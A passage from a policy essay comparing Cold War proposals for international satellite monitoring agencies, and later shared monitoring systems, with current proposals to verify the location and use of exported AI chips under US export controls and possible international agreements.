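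The superpowers' preference for dealing directly with each other largely explains why they kept their pictures of Soviet and American territory. The 1972 agreements protected satellites only as means of verification, and Moscow still called other kinds of space reconnaissance espionage. The American working group expected Moscow to treat the publication of pictures of Soviet targets as a betrayal of trust and a misuse of verification satellites. Moscow could have responded with more camouflage, electronic interference or, in the unlikely extreme, attacks on satellites. If Washington had given the agency a photograph of a Soviet base, Moscow could have claimed that the satellite had lost its protection. The United States would then have risked its own ability to count Soviet missiles in order to help other states verify the number.

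This danger was much smaller for a picture of a border in Africa or the Middle East. The working group expected Moscow to disapprove of such releases and lobby against them, but nothing worse. A preference for direct dealing does not explain why Washington would not share pictures of other countries' disputes.

Fear of adverse verdicts might explain why the United States kept its imagery. Turner listed the threat to covert American operations among the possible disadvantages of his own plan. If the United States had been secretly sending weapons to rebels through an airstrip in a third country, that country's government could have asked the agency to photograph the country's territory, and Washington would have had no right under the French rules to block the request. Washington could have withheld its own pictures, but it could not have stopped the agency from using Soviet ones or, later,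 pictures from the agency's own satellites. Turner judged that the benefits were greater, but his list shows that a CIA director could see the problem. No document shows that anyone raised it in 1978.

The monopoly also had practical value. In the interagency paper of August 1978, officials considered releasing satellite evidence, publicly or in private, about crises, arms shipments, border violations and nuclear capabilities. France had similar work in mind for the agency, but Washington would have chosen the crisis, the picture and the audience itself. It had long briefed its allies on the same terms. *Cold War Space Policy and Observation Satellites*, a study from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), describes those allies, including France, as subject to an American information monopoly.

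If the United States had opposed the agency only to protect the superpowers' monopoly, its opposition should have weakened as other countries launched satellites. Curien, the head of the French space agency, claimed in 1981, in *European Satellite Surveillance Urged by France's CNES Head*, that the two superpowers no longer had exclusive command of high-quality observation from space. Turner changed his mind for much the same reason. The American government did not change its position, even after the first French SPOT satellite reached orbit. But American pictures were still far sharper than anything France could sell, so the United States had an advantage to protect.

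Preserving the monopoly and protecting sources and methods are the hardest motives to tell apart, because both gave Washington a reason to withhold its current pictures. Its handling of old pictures should distinguish them. The interagency paper noted that the government held a large stock of images from satellites it no longer flew, and that releasing pictures from satellites that returned film might be more acceptable than releasing newer ones. The older pictures could have helped the proposed agency train its interpreters and start its archive, and a government that cared only about protecting its latest cameras could have offered them at little risk.

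Washington never offered the proposed agency its old photographs, which seems to suggest that it wanted to preserve the superpowers' monopoly on satellite imagery. But some American agencies had already argued that any release would lead to demands for more until nothing was safe. An official who accepted that argument would have withheld even the oldest pictures, if only to protect the newest cameras. A record of American officials discussing whether to offer old photographs to the agency, and what they thought they would lose by it, could settle the question.

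## Shared monitoring that was built later

Governments kept proposing international monitoring bodies after the French plan stalled in 1983, and in the 1990s they built a few shared systems. The declassified papers do not settle why the superpowers kept their satellite pictures to themselves, but these later cases provide a different kind of evidence by showing which arrangements governments accepted when the ownership of the equipment, the membership or the data rules changed.

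### Successors that also failed

Canada pursued a smaller version of the French idea. Spar Aerospace studied two satellites for the Canadian foreign ministry, both called PAXSAT, from the Latin for peace. The first study, finished in February 1985, was of PAXSAT A, which would have inspected other satellites to find out whether they carried weapons. Spar's 1986 design, PAXSAT B, was for monitoring armies in Europe.

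The argument for PAXSAT A was that launches are expensive, so designers fit a satellite closely to its task, and its outside therefore reveals a good deal about its purpose. As Dorn describes the study, PAXSAT A would have photographed another satellite's antennas, listened to its radio signals and measured how much fuel it burnt when it changed orbit. Analysts could have calculated the force on the satellite from the fuel burnt, divided that by its acceleration to find its mass, and then estimated its density, a clue to what was inside.

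According to the United Nations' *Study on the application of confidence-building measures in outer space* (1993), PAXSAT B had to be able to reach any point in the treaty area within 36 hours, in case one side suddenly broke out of the agreement, and to survey the whole area every 30 to 40 days. Europe is often cloudy, so it needed radar as well as cameras. Spar's engineers calculated that two radar satellites at 800 kilometres could look at any site in Europe every 36 hours and cover all of it in a week. Two satellites with cameras, flying lower, would have needed three and a half days to reach a site. The engineers concluded that countries other than the superpowers had the technology to build the system by the mid or late 1990s.

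The Canadian plan avoided the French plan's weakest point because it did not need American or Soviet pictures. Dorn (1987), in *PAXSAT*, called the plan a "scaled down version of ISMA" that suited the politics of the time better. But Canada had no treaty for either satellite to check, and it had not decided who would receive the data.

PAXSAT B had a suitable treaty in November 1990, when the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed to limit their tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons in Europe. The treaty allowed for "multinational technical means" of verification, which would have covered a jointly owned satellite, but no government built one. The parties used inspectors, who could walk round a base and count the tanks, and those with satellites used their own. The Canadians had shown that other countries could build the satellite, but by 1990 its intended users had a cheaper way to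 do most of its work. Canada was also looking at aircraft. Science for Peace's *Technologies for Peace* reports that in September 1989 the Canadian foreign minister, Joe Clark, told the General Assembly about a completed Canadian study of aerial surveillance for peacekeeping.

The Soviet Union, which had voted against the French agency in 1982, proposed a very similar one in June 1988 at the General Assembly's third special session on disarmament. According to the United Nations, the International Space Monitoring Agency would have collected information from national satellites and answered requests from the UN and individual states about treaty compliance and local wars. Much as in the first two stages of the French plan, it would have started with a centre to convert different countries' data into a common form, and later added stations to receive pictures from members' satellites almost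 as soon as they were recorded.

The Soviet Union had now publicly accepted that an international body should have the results of its satellite monitoring. The offer was still vague, since "results" could have meant finished reports instead of photographs, and Moscow did not commit itself to any particular pictures. The United States, the other main satellite owner, had not changed its position. In March 1988 the Soviet Union had also proposed an inspectorate that would examine every satellite before launch to make sure it was not a weapon. The United States replied that existing treaties made this unnecessary. Doyle (1998), in *Confidence Building Measures Using Space Resources*, called the American argument untenable, since those treaties do not cover every weapon in space and not every state has joined them. The special session ended without an agreed final document, and the Soviet Union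 ceased to exist three and a half years later, so nobody found out whether Moscow would have handed over pictures.

France, meanwhile, had cut its plan down to the first stage. At the same session in 1988 it proposed a Satellite Image Processing Agency, which it also put to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, in 1989. The agency would have collected images from existing civilian satellites, analysed them for its members and trained interpreters. Its tasks would have ranged from estimating the size of armies before disarmament talks to helping after natural disasters. In July 1989 France also proposed a centre to track objects in orbit and warn their owners of close passes. The centre would have had no power to regulate anyone, and Doyle reports that governments did not seriously consider the proposal.

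The image agency is the most instructive of these failures because France had removed almost every obstacle. The agency would have needed no secret pictures and no rockets, and the UN experts estimated that such a centre would be cheap compared with satellites. Governments more likely saw little use for it. Civilian pictures were still too coarse for counting weapons, and a government that wanted them could buy them without waiting for the UN. Because the pictures were already on sale, superpower secrecy is a poor explanation for the failure. Doyle thinks cost most likely defeated the original agency, and he may be right about its satellites, but cost does not explain the fate of the cheap version well.

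After the Cold War a few specialists revived the idea. Hashimoto (1994), a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, wanted a new feasibility study of an agency that would rely heavily on civilian satellites. In *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, he pointed out that the UN had begun 15 peacekeeping missions in the 41 years to 1988 and 19 in the six years since. As an example of what was possible, he described a system that the Japanese aerospace industry had proposed in 1987 for monitoring the environment and natural disasters. Its 38 satellites, 12 of them for relaying data, would have covered the whole earth at least once a day, at a resolution of 2 metres at best, whereas Landsat returned to a given place every 16 days.

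Hashimoto wrote that a resolution of 2 metres was enough to detect the objects an agency would look for, but the table he reprinted from the UN experts' 1981 report does not quite support this. It gives 4.5 metres for detecting an aircraft, 1.5 metres for a vehicle and 0.9 metres for artillery, so the proposed Japanese satellites would have found bombers on an airfield but missed many of the lorries and guns around it. Nobody built the system, and governments did not commission the study.

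### Pictures that anyone could buy

France did more to end the superpowers' monopoly on satellite monitoring by selling images than by proposing the agency. The first SPOT satellite reached orbit in February 1986, and its operators sold images to customers anywhere. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl two months later, the Soviet government said very little at first, but foreign newspapers and television stations soon had SPOT and Landsat images of the plant.

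The writer Arthur C. Clarke, who supported the French agency, predicted in 1982 that the beginnings of such a system would soon be available to all countries "whether the superpowers wish it or not". John McLucas, a former director of the National Reconnaissance Office, warned in 1985 that commercial organisations would distribute high-quality pictures widely. According to Dorn, he also expected the military to press to keep their resolution low.

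The pictures stayed coarse for almost a decade. In 1994 the sharpest civilian images Hashimoto could list were SPOT's, with a resolution of 10 metres. That year President Clinton decided to let American companies sell much sharper images, and three groups of firms were soon planning satellites with a resolution of about 1 metre. Later satellites can be compared with the two standards in the experts' 1981 report, which were 3 to 5 metres for surveying large areas and 0.5 metres for a close look.

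| Year | What a customer could buy | Against the experts' standards |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | SPOT, 10 metres | Meets neither |
| 1999 | IKONOS, about 1 metre | Sharp enough for area surveillance, but covers little ground |
| 2001 | QuickBird, about 0.6 metres | Close to the close-look standard |
| 2008 | GeoEye-1, sold at 0.5 metres | Meets the close-look standard |
| 2014 | WorldView-3, about 0.3 metres | Better than the close-look standard |
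| 2017 | Planet's small satellites, 3 to 5 metres, nearly all land every day | Meets the area-surveillance standard |

Private companies reached the close-look standard 27 years after the experts' final report. State A, which suspected its neighbour B of moving tanks into a demilitarised strip, could now order a picture of the strip at half-metre resolution without B's consent or the involvement of the Security Council or an agency. Researchers and journalists can do the same, and they regularly publish pictures of missile sites and troop movements that only two governments could have seen in 1978. UNOSAT, a small UN office dating from 2001, analyses satellite images, mainly for relief agencies and other UN bodies. It is the UN's nearest equivalent to the first stage of the agency France proposed, although no disarmament treaty depends on it.

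Commercial satellite images do not provide everything France wanted. Two states can buy the same image and disagree about what it shows, and there is no impartial body that both have agreed to consult. Governments can also limit access to images. American firms need a licence from the US government, which can restrict what they collect and sell. A 1996 law kept them from selling images of Israel that were sharper than those on sale elsewhere. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the US government bought exclusive rights to IKONOS images of the country. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through a US government system.

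A customer cut off by its supplier can now turn to firms in other countries, so the dependence is less severe than the one the French plan would have created. But commercial pictures would help less in a dispute between the superpowers. Johan Swahn, a Swedish researcher whom Dorn quotes, argued in 1986 that an agency could confirm or refute one superpower's accusation against the other only if its satellites were at least as good as theirs.

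### Western Europe's image centre

Western Europe later built a shared monitoring body of the kind France had failed to get from the UN. In the early 1980s Bhupendra Jasani, the reconnaissance specialist who had helped the UN experts, and others suggested a regional agency, which might worry the superpowers and other governments less because it would watch a smaller part of the world. On 27 June 1991 the ministers of the Western European Union, a defence pact of nine states that included France, Britain and Germany, decided to set up a centre for interpreting satellite images. Its official purpose was to verify disarmament agreements.

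Doyle gives the budget as 38 million European currency units (ECU), or $43.4 million, which was to cover preparations and the first three years of work by about 30 staff. The UN experts' figures for a similar centre come to between $83 million and $98 million over three years. The European centre's budget was about half that, and less after adjusting for eleven years of inflation. Member states' shares averaged about $1.6 million a year.

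The centre opened in 1993 at Torrejón, near Madrid. It had no satellites of its own, and its analysts used pictures from SPOT, Landsat and the European radar satellite ERS, much as Hubert Curien had suggested in 1981 for an international agency. From the mid-1990s it also received pictures from Helios, a military satellite owned by France, Italy and Spain. The three governments kept control of the satellite and shared its images by agreement.

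Because its members were allies, the centre avoided several problems that had troubled the UN plan. All nine could see the results because none regarded another as a likely enemy, and they expected to use the centre to monitor areas outside the alliance, in the Balkans, Eastern Europe and the Mediterranean. Nobody had asked it to rule on whether a member had broken a treaty. The centre therefore did not show that rival states would accept a common interpreter. Even among allies, it had a difficult start. Doyle, writing in 1998, mentions funding problems and "continuing questions of its viability", though he also calls the centre the only successful project of its kind so far.

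The European Union took over the centre at the beginning of 2002 and renamed it the EU Satellite Centre, which still operates at Torrejón. Its analysts work for the EU's foreign policy chief, member governments and EU missions abroad. By arrangement, they also work for some outside organisations, including the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which sent observers to eastern Ukraine in 2014. The centre now works much more on crises than on disarmament treaties.

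The centre still has no satellites of its own after more than thirty years. Its history suggests that an image centre can survive indefinitely without reaching the later stages of the French plan, provided its members or commercial suppliers provide good enough images.

### Pictures for the nuclear inspectors

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, came closest to testing the first stage of the French plan when a superpower shared secret photographs with it. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in a small amount. The inspectors' chemical samples suggested that it had done so several times. If so, it must have produced more waste than it had declared, and perhaps more plutonium.

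The United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite pictures of North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon, taken over several years. They indicated that workers had buried and disguised a building that looked like a store for nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, asked to inspect two sites, and North Korea refused. On 22 February the agency showed the American pictures to its 35-member Board of Governors in a closed session. Three days later the board called on North Korea to let the inspectors in. North Korea objected to the use of intelligence from a hostile country, and on 12 March announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

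Washington could therefore share sharp pictures when it wanted to. It chose the target, the moment and the audience, and the pictures helped a policy it already favoured. It had no standing duty to supply images, but the episode shows that an international body could handle them. The pictures worked best as a supplement to inspection, as Egypt had proposed in 1979. The chemical samples raised the suspicion, and the photographs showed inspectors where to look.

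North Korea's complaint had some merit as well, because the IAEA could not know what the Americans had left out. In the early 2000s the IAEA set up its own unit to analyse commercial satellite images, which it buys from several suppliers so that no single government chooses what it sees. Its analysts compare the images with states' declarations and inspectors' reports, and the agency keeps most of the results confidential. After North Korea expelled the last inspectors in 2009, the agency had to monitor Yongbyon largely through such images. It has reported signs of activity at the reactor and other plants there, but it cannot measure from the images how much plutonium they have produced.

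### The test-ban network

In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases. About 90 percent of the system now works.

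The host countries own and run most of the stations. Data travel to a centre in Vienna, where staff locate each event and publish lists of events. Every state that has signed the treaty can have both the lists and the raw data. By contrast, France's expert had preferred that the satellite monitoring agency not share its raw images. The treaty leaves the final judgement about the nature of an event to governments, so the staff in Vienna do not announce that a state has tested a bomb.

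The seismic stations detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, from 2006 to 2017. The network costs roughly $130 million a year. That is close to the experts' estimate of $150 million a year for a close-look satellite, but their estimate was in 1980 dollars and would be much higher after inflation. Governments were thus willing to pay for shared monitoring on a fairly large scale.

Earthquake data are much easier to share than satellite photographs because they don't reveal military sites such as air bases. Countries also have a reason to share them, since no single country's instruments can monitor nuclear tests well. Dorn notes that analysts sometimes need readings from stations in several parts of the world to identify a test, so every country with stations gains from other countries' readings. Even the United States, which has its own worldwide detection system, benefits from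 stations on Russian and Chinese soil. A superpower that lent satellite photographs in 1980 would have received nothing similar in return. Norway offered its large seismic observatory to an international network as early as 1978, but no owner of reconnaissance satellites offered France anything that year.

The negotiators left satellites out of the system. The treaty only commits its parties to examine satellite monitoring as a possible addition.

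The network also has serious weaknesses. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until then, on-site inspections are not available. Once the treaty is in force, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council could vote to launch one, and no state could veto it. Host states can also stop sending data. Several Russian radiation stations did so for some days in August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian naval test range released radiation. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary.

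### Open Skies by aeroplane

Eisenhower's 1955 offer became a treaty after President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989. Twenty-five members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. Hashimoto, writing before the treaty took effect in 2002, saw it as an unusual limit on states' sovereignty over their airspace, since any member could fly over the whole territory of another with 72 hours' notice.

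The treaty dealt with secrecy by limiting how much detail the cameras could record. Photographs could have a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, which by the Canadian engineers' figures is enough to recognise a tank but not quite enough to identify its model. The cameras had to be of types that every member could buy. Officers of the observed country flew on board and could insist on using their own country's aircraft. Each side kept a copy of the pictures, any other member could buy one, and each government drew its own conclusions from them.

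Members flew more than 1,500 missions and could arrange extra flights in a crisis. In December 2018, after Russia had seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, the United States and several allies flew over Ukraine at its request. France had wanted its agency to provide this kind of service.

The United States left the treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. American critics also argued that satellites already gave the United States better pictures. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their pictures to the United States, was not satisfied with the replies, and left in December 2021. The treaty continues among the other members, nearly all of them European, but they can no longer use it to fly over Russia, the country most of them want to watch.

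Both withdrawals involved problems that governments had raised in 1979. The United States, which had the best satellites, gained least from sharing, and Russia no longer trusted the rules about who would see the results.

### Which conditions go with success

| System | Started | Owner of the equipment | Who receives the data | Who interprets | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Satellite Centre | 1993 | Companies and member states | Member states, EU bodies, some partners | The centre's staff | Operating |
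| American pictures for the IAEA | 1993 | United States | The agency and its board | The agency, with material the Americans selected | A single well-known case |
| Commercial pictures for the IAEA | Early 2000s | Companies | The agency, which reports findings to its board | The agency's staff | Operating |
| Test-ban network | 1996 | Mostly host states | All signatories | Vienna staff locate events, governments judge them | Operating, treaty not in force |
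| Open Skies flights | Signed 1992, in force 2002 | Member states | All members that want copies | Each government | Operating without the United States and Russia |

These systems share some features that the proposed French agency lacked, but the comparison should also include the proposals that failed. A feature that the failed proposals also had cannot by itself explain why these systems succeeded.

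| Case | Needed a superpower's secret data | Data of limited sensitivity | Specific treaty to check | Allies only | Governments judge compliance | Built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French agency, first stage (1978) | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| PAXSAT B (1986) | No | Partly | Under negotiation | No | Undecided | No |
| Soviet agency (1988) | Yes | No | No | No | Undecided | No |
| French image agency (1988) | No | Yes | No | No | Undecided | No |
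| EU Satellite Centre | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IAEA, American pictures | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, the agency and its board | Once |
| IAEA, commercial pictures | No | Yes | Yes | No | No, the agency and its board | Yes |
| Test-ban network | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open Skies flights | No | Yes, by agreed limits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, then weakened |

Every lasting system used new or purchased equipment, or equipment that its members were content to share. None required the United States or the Soviet Union to give up an existing secret source. But this independence was not enough, because PAXSAT B and the reduced French agency had it too and were never built. Limiting the sensitivity of the data was not enough either, since the reduced French agency would have handled the least sensitive pictures of all and governments still ignored it.

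Having a specific treaty to check better distinguishes the bodies that were built from those that were not. The IAEA, the test-ban network and the Open Skies flights each had a defined job under an agreement that governments already wanted. The French and Soviet proposals offered a general service to states that might need it later. PAXSAT B is only a partial exception, since its engineers designed it for a treaty that nobody had yet concluded. The EU Satellite Centre is the real exception, because it had no particular treaty to check, but its members were allies with a common interest in the crises around them. In these cases, the bodies that got started had either a specific treaty or an alliance behind them.

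Leaving the verdict to governments seems to matter mainly where rivals are members. The test-ban and Open Skies negotiators chose to distribute evidence and let each government judge it, which avoided the quarrels over compliance that the United States had predicted in 1979. The IAEA reaches its own conclusions, which it can do because states accepted its inspections in legally binding agreements before any dispute arose.

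The comparison also shows that shared monitoring depends in part on what the strongest member gets in return. American seismologists need readings from other countries' soil, and the United States still supports the test-ban network although it has not ratified the treaty behind it. It left the Open Skies Treaty, whose pictures American photo-interpreters did not need.

Nine cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they are not independent of each other. France was behind two of the failures, and two of the successes belong to the same agency. All the successes came after the Cold War, when rival governments were more willing to share in general, so better relations might explain the results as well as the design of the bodies does. The cases are also limited to those that later writers thought worth recording, and the conditions are easier to see once the outcomes are known. "Built"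 also means different things in different cases, since one system has lost its two most important members and another rests on a treaty that is not in force.

A fairer test would start from a full list of proposals. Dorn's list of proposed bodies to verify disarmament has 28 entries from 1945 to 1989, some of which restate earlier plans. Only two clearly led to working organisations. One was the IAEA, which began with a limited task in civilian nuclear energy and acquired its largest inspection duties from a treaty. The other was a small armaments control agency that the members of the Western European Union, all allies, set up in the 1950s. Both fit the pattern of the later cases. The list also shows that governments rarely created any international verification body, even when the proposal did not require satellite photographs.

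## Does the satellite case carry over to AI chip monitoring?

Researchers have proposed that an international body check how countries use AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Such a body would have to know where the chips are. American companies design most of the advanced ones, and the United States restricts their sale to China and several other countries, so the US government can learn more than anyone else about where they are. In 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar advantage with satellite photographs, which neither would share.

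### What a government can know about exported chips

A company that needs an export licence must tell the US Commerce Department what it is selling, to whom and where. The department widened this requirement in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a US licence to receive advanced chips, because the department saw a high risk that the chips would end up in China. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) adds that a data centre abroad may also need one if it starts supplying significant computing power to a company headquartered in China.

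Licences and customs declarations show where a chip was supposed to go. A smuggler can buy chips legally through a company in Malaysia and then send them on under a false description. Investigators have to follow such shipments through many countries and companies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for this work, as far too short of resources to do it.

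| Source | What it can show | What it misses | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Approved buyer, quantity and destination | Resale after delivery | Commerce Department, exporter |
| Customs declarations | What the exporter claims to have shipped | False descriptions, onward smuggling | Each country's customs service |
| Intelligence and criminal inquiries | Particular smuggling networks | Most chips | The government that investigates |
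| Chip location verification | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner says | What the chip is doing, and for whom | Chip designer or cloud company, and the Commerce Department if it asks |

Chip location verification usually relies on signal travel time. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply within 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

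A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because a delay of thirty milliseconds could mean that the chip is in Shenzhen or that the network in Singapore is busy. A chip that never answers may be in China or may just be switched off. The method also fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from a computer in Singapore. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait.

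Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, introduced a tool of this kind called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. It combines signal delays with data that servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool is free and open source, and it monitors more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

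The tool would let Nvidia confirm the identity and location of chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia has given no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has not announced any penalty for customers who refuse.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called compulsory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the checks, points to working prototypes on the H100, an older Nvidia chip. Nvidia's announcement in November leaves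 little doubt that a basic check is possible, but it is still unclear how well the check would withstand a determined smuggler, or whether it would give hackers a new way in, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law fears.

### The Chip Security Act and China's response

In early December 2026 Congress was close to making location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members, including Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Senators then included it in their version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century, but the House's version had no comparable chip provisions.

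On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to agree that the final defence bill should include the measure. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the talks. Congressional leaders had not yet released the text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it.

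*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, shows how the law might work, though the final text may differ. It would have given the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country on the department's list. The department could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, statements from a trustworthy company that controls the chips, signals to a trusted server, or some other method.

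The department could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip and require companies to supply the information, but it wouldn't have to. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticised the same gap in the version that the House committee approved. Rehman also criticised that version's periodic inspections, because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about inspections is consistent with the usual practice in nuclear inspection, where some visits come at short notice.

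Huizenga's text also did not direct the department to require a kill switch, with which somebody could turn off a chip remotely, and it did not require physical changes to the hardware. It did not apply to chips inside the United States, so the department's record would have listed chips in Malaysia and France but none in Texas.

China responded to the idea of location checks soon after the bill appeared. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia sold in China. The regulator mentioned that American lawmakers had called for location tracking and that US experts had claimed Nvidia's chips already had mature tracking and remote shutdown technology (Export Compliance Daily, *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips*, 2025). Nvidia told the Associated Press that its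 chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely (Fortune, 2025).

Later Chinese statements were broader. In July 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the inclusion of the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports in the defence bill. Its spokesman, Liu Chang, said that arbitrary damage to global supply chains "serves no one's interest" and asked the United States to stop "weaponising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in November, but the ministry was objecting to the new licence rule, not to location checks.

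The 2025 summons is therefore the best evidence of how China sees location checks. It may also have served other purposes, such as encouraging Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but the regulator treated a tracking feature as a security threat before any law required such a feature.

### Who proposes joint verification

None of the American measures would give an international body any data, but several recent works propose checking future AI agreements through chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) covers the whole supply chain. It suggests that companies document each transfer and storage of chip components, and that inspectors and cameras watch the factories to confirm how many chips they make. Countries could also share a list of restricted destinations, so that exporters would in effect need a licence from an international authority.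 That would take away a power the United States now uses alone. The paper concedes that such controls would be hard to protect against a country that later decided to break the agreement.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, goes much further. It would ban large-scale AI training and monitor the remaining uses of AI chips with tamper-proof cameras, inspectors and devices on the chips. If the treaty's technical body could not be confident that certain chips complied, their owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. An executive council could also disable chips remotely, which is close to what the Chinese regulator said it feared from Nvidia.

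Knowing where the chips are is not enough for these plans, because the same chip can run a permitted chatbot or train a forbidden model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that an inspector would find no physical trace of the difference. It describes "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which are controls built into the chips. An earlier report had proposed them mainly to strengthen US export controls and only secondarily for international agreements. One version would let chips run only computations allowed by rules that several countries had agreed on. According to the earlier report, such mechanisms are possible in principle but would likely take several years to develop and deploy.

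Rehman's suggestion is the closest to how France wanted to start. Rehman argues that the Commerce Department's optional record of exported chips could later be very useful for verifying a treaty. An international body would then begin with data that one government had collected for its own purposes, just as the monitoring agency would have begun with borrowed photographs. The comparison that follows, between the French agency and chip monitoring, does not come from any of these proposals.

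### Where the two cases are alike

The United States would hold most of the data in both cases. Its position on chips is stronger in one way than its position on satellites was in 1978, when the Soviet Union had its own satellites and could contradict American claims. China's records cover chips that Chinese companies design, so Chinese officials could not use them to check an American claim about Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

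Releasing the data might also expose how the government got it. Suppose Washington told an international body that a company had lost 3,000 chips. The company's managers would learn that somebody had noticed, and they might work out who had told the government. The United States expressed this worry in 1979, when it said that released satellite data could help others evade agreements.

The worry about revealing methods applies strongly to intelligence but only weakly to signal checks. A smuggler who knows how the check works still can't make a signal travel faster, so the method can be public as long as the keys inside the chips stay secret. Nvidia has already published Fleet Intelligence's code. If the US government refused to share even the results of these checks, it would need another reason, such as protecting the chip owners' business secrets.

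The United States would have reasons to keep records of chip locations to itself. Under Huizenga's amendment, the Commerce Department could vary the required checks by region and by company in light of "foreign policy objectives". If only Washington knew where the chips were, it could warn a friendly country quietly about smuggling, publicise the same offence in an unfriendly one, and reward cooperation with looser rules. If other governments saw the records, they could ask why it had ignored a large diversion through an ally. These reasons resemble two possible motives for its refusal to share satellite pictures, which were to preserve a valuable monopoly and to avoid adverse findings.

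### Where they differ

A satellite could photograph a missile base without the owner's help, but a location check works only if the chip's owner keeps the software running and the network connected. The owner can disconnect the chip, try to tamper with it or buy from someone else. This gives buyers some power over the monitoring that the countries under observation in 1978 lacked. So far American officials and firms have used access to the chips as the incentive to accept monitoring. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped customers get approval. A government that can get good enough chips elsewhere has less reason to agree to monitoring.

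Private companies also run much of the system. The American government owned its reconnaissance satellites and classified their pictures, whereas Nvidia owns Fleet Intelligence and its customers operate the chips. A company that sells in many countries might want to share, because a neutral check could reassure a foreign government that Washington was not misusing the tool. But Nvidia is subject to American law and announced its new requirement while Congress was investigating its compliance with export controls. It is unlikely to give an international body anything that the US government wants to withhold.

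The purpose of the monitoring matters more. Under the 1972 agreements, the superpowers tolerated each other's satellites, which checked limits that both had accepted. The Chip Security Act supports a policy of denying advanced chips to China, which has accepted no such limit and gains nothing if the checks work. The Soviet complaint of 1982 about control without disarmament would apply much better to American chip tracking than it did to the French agency.

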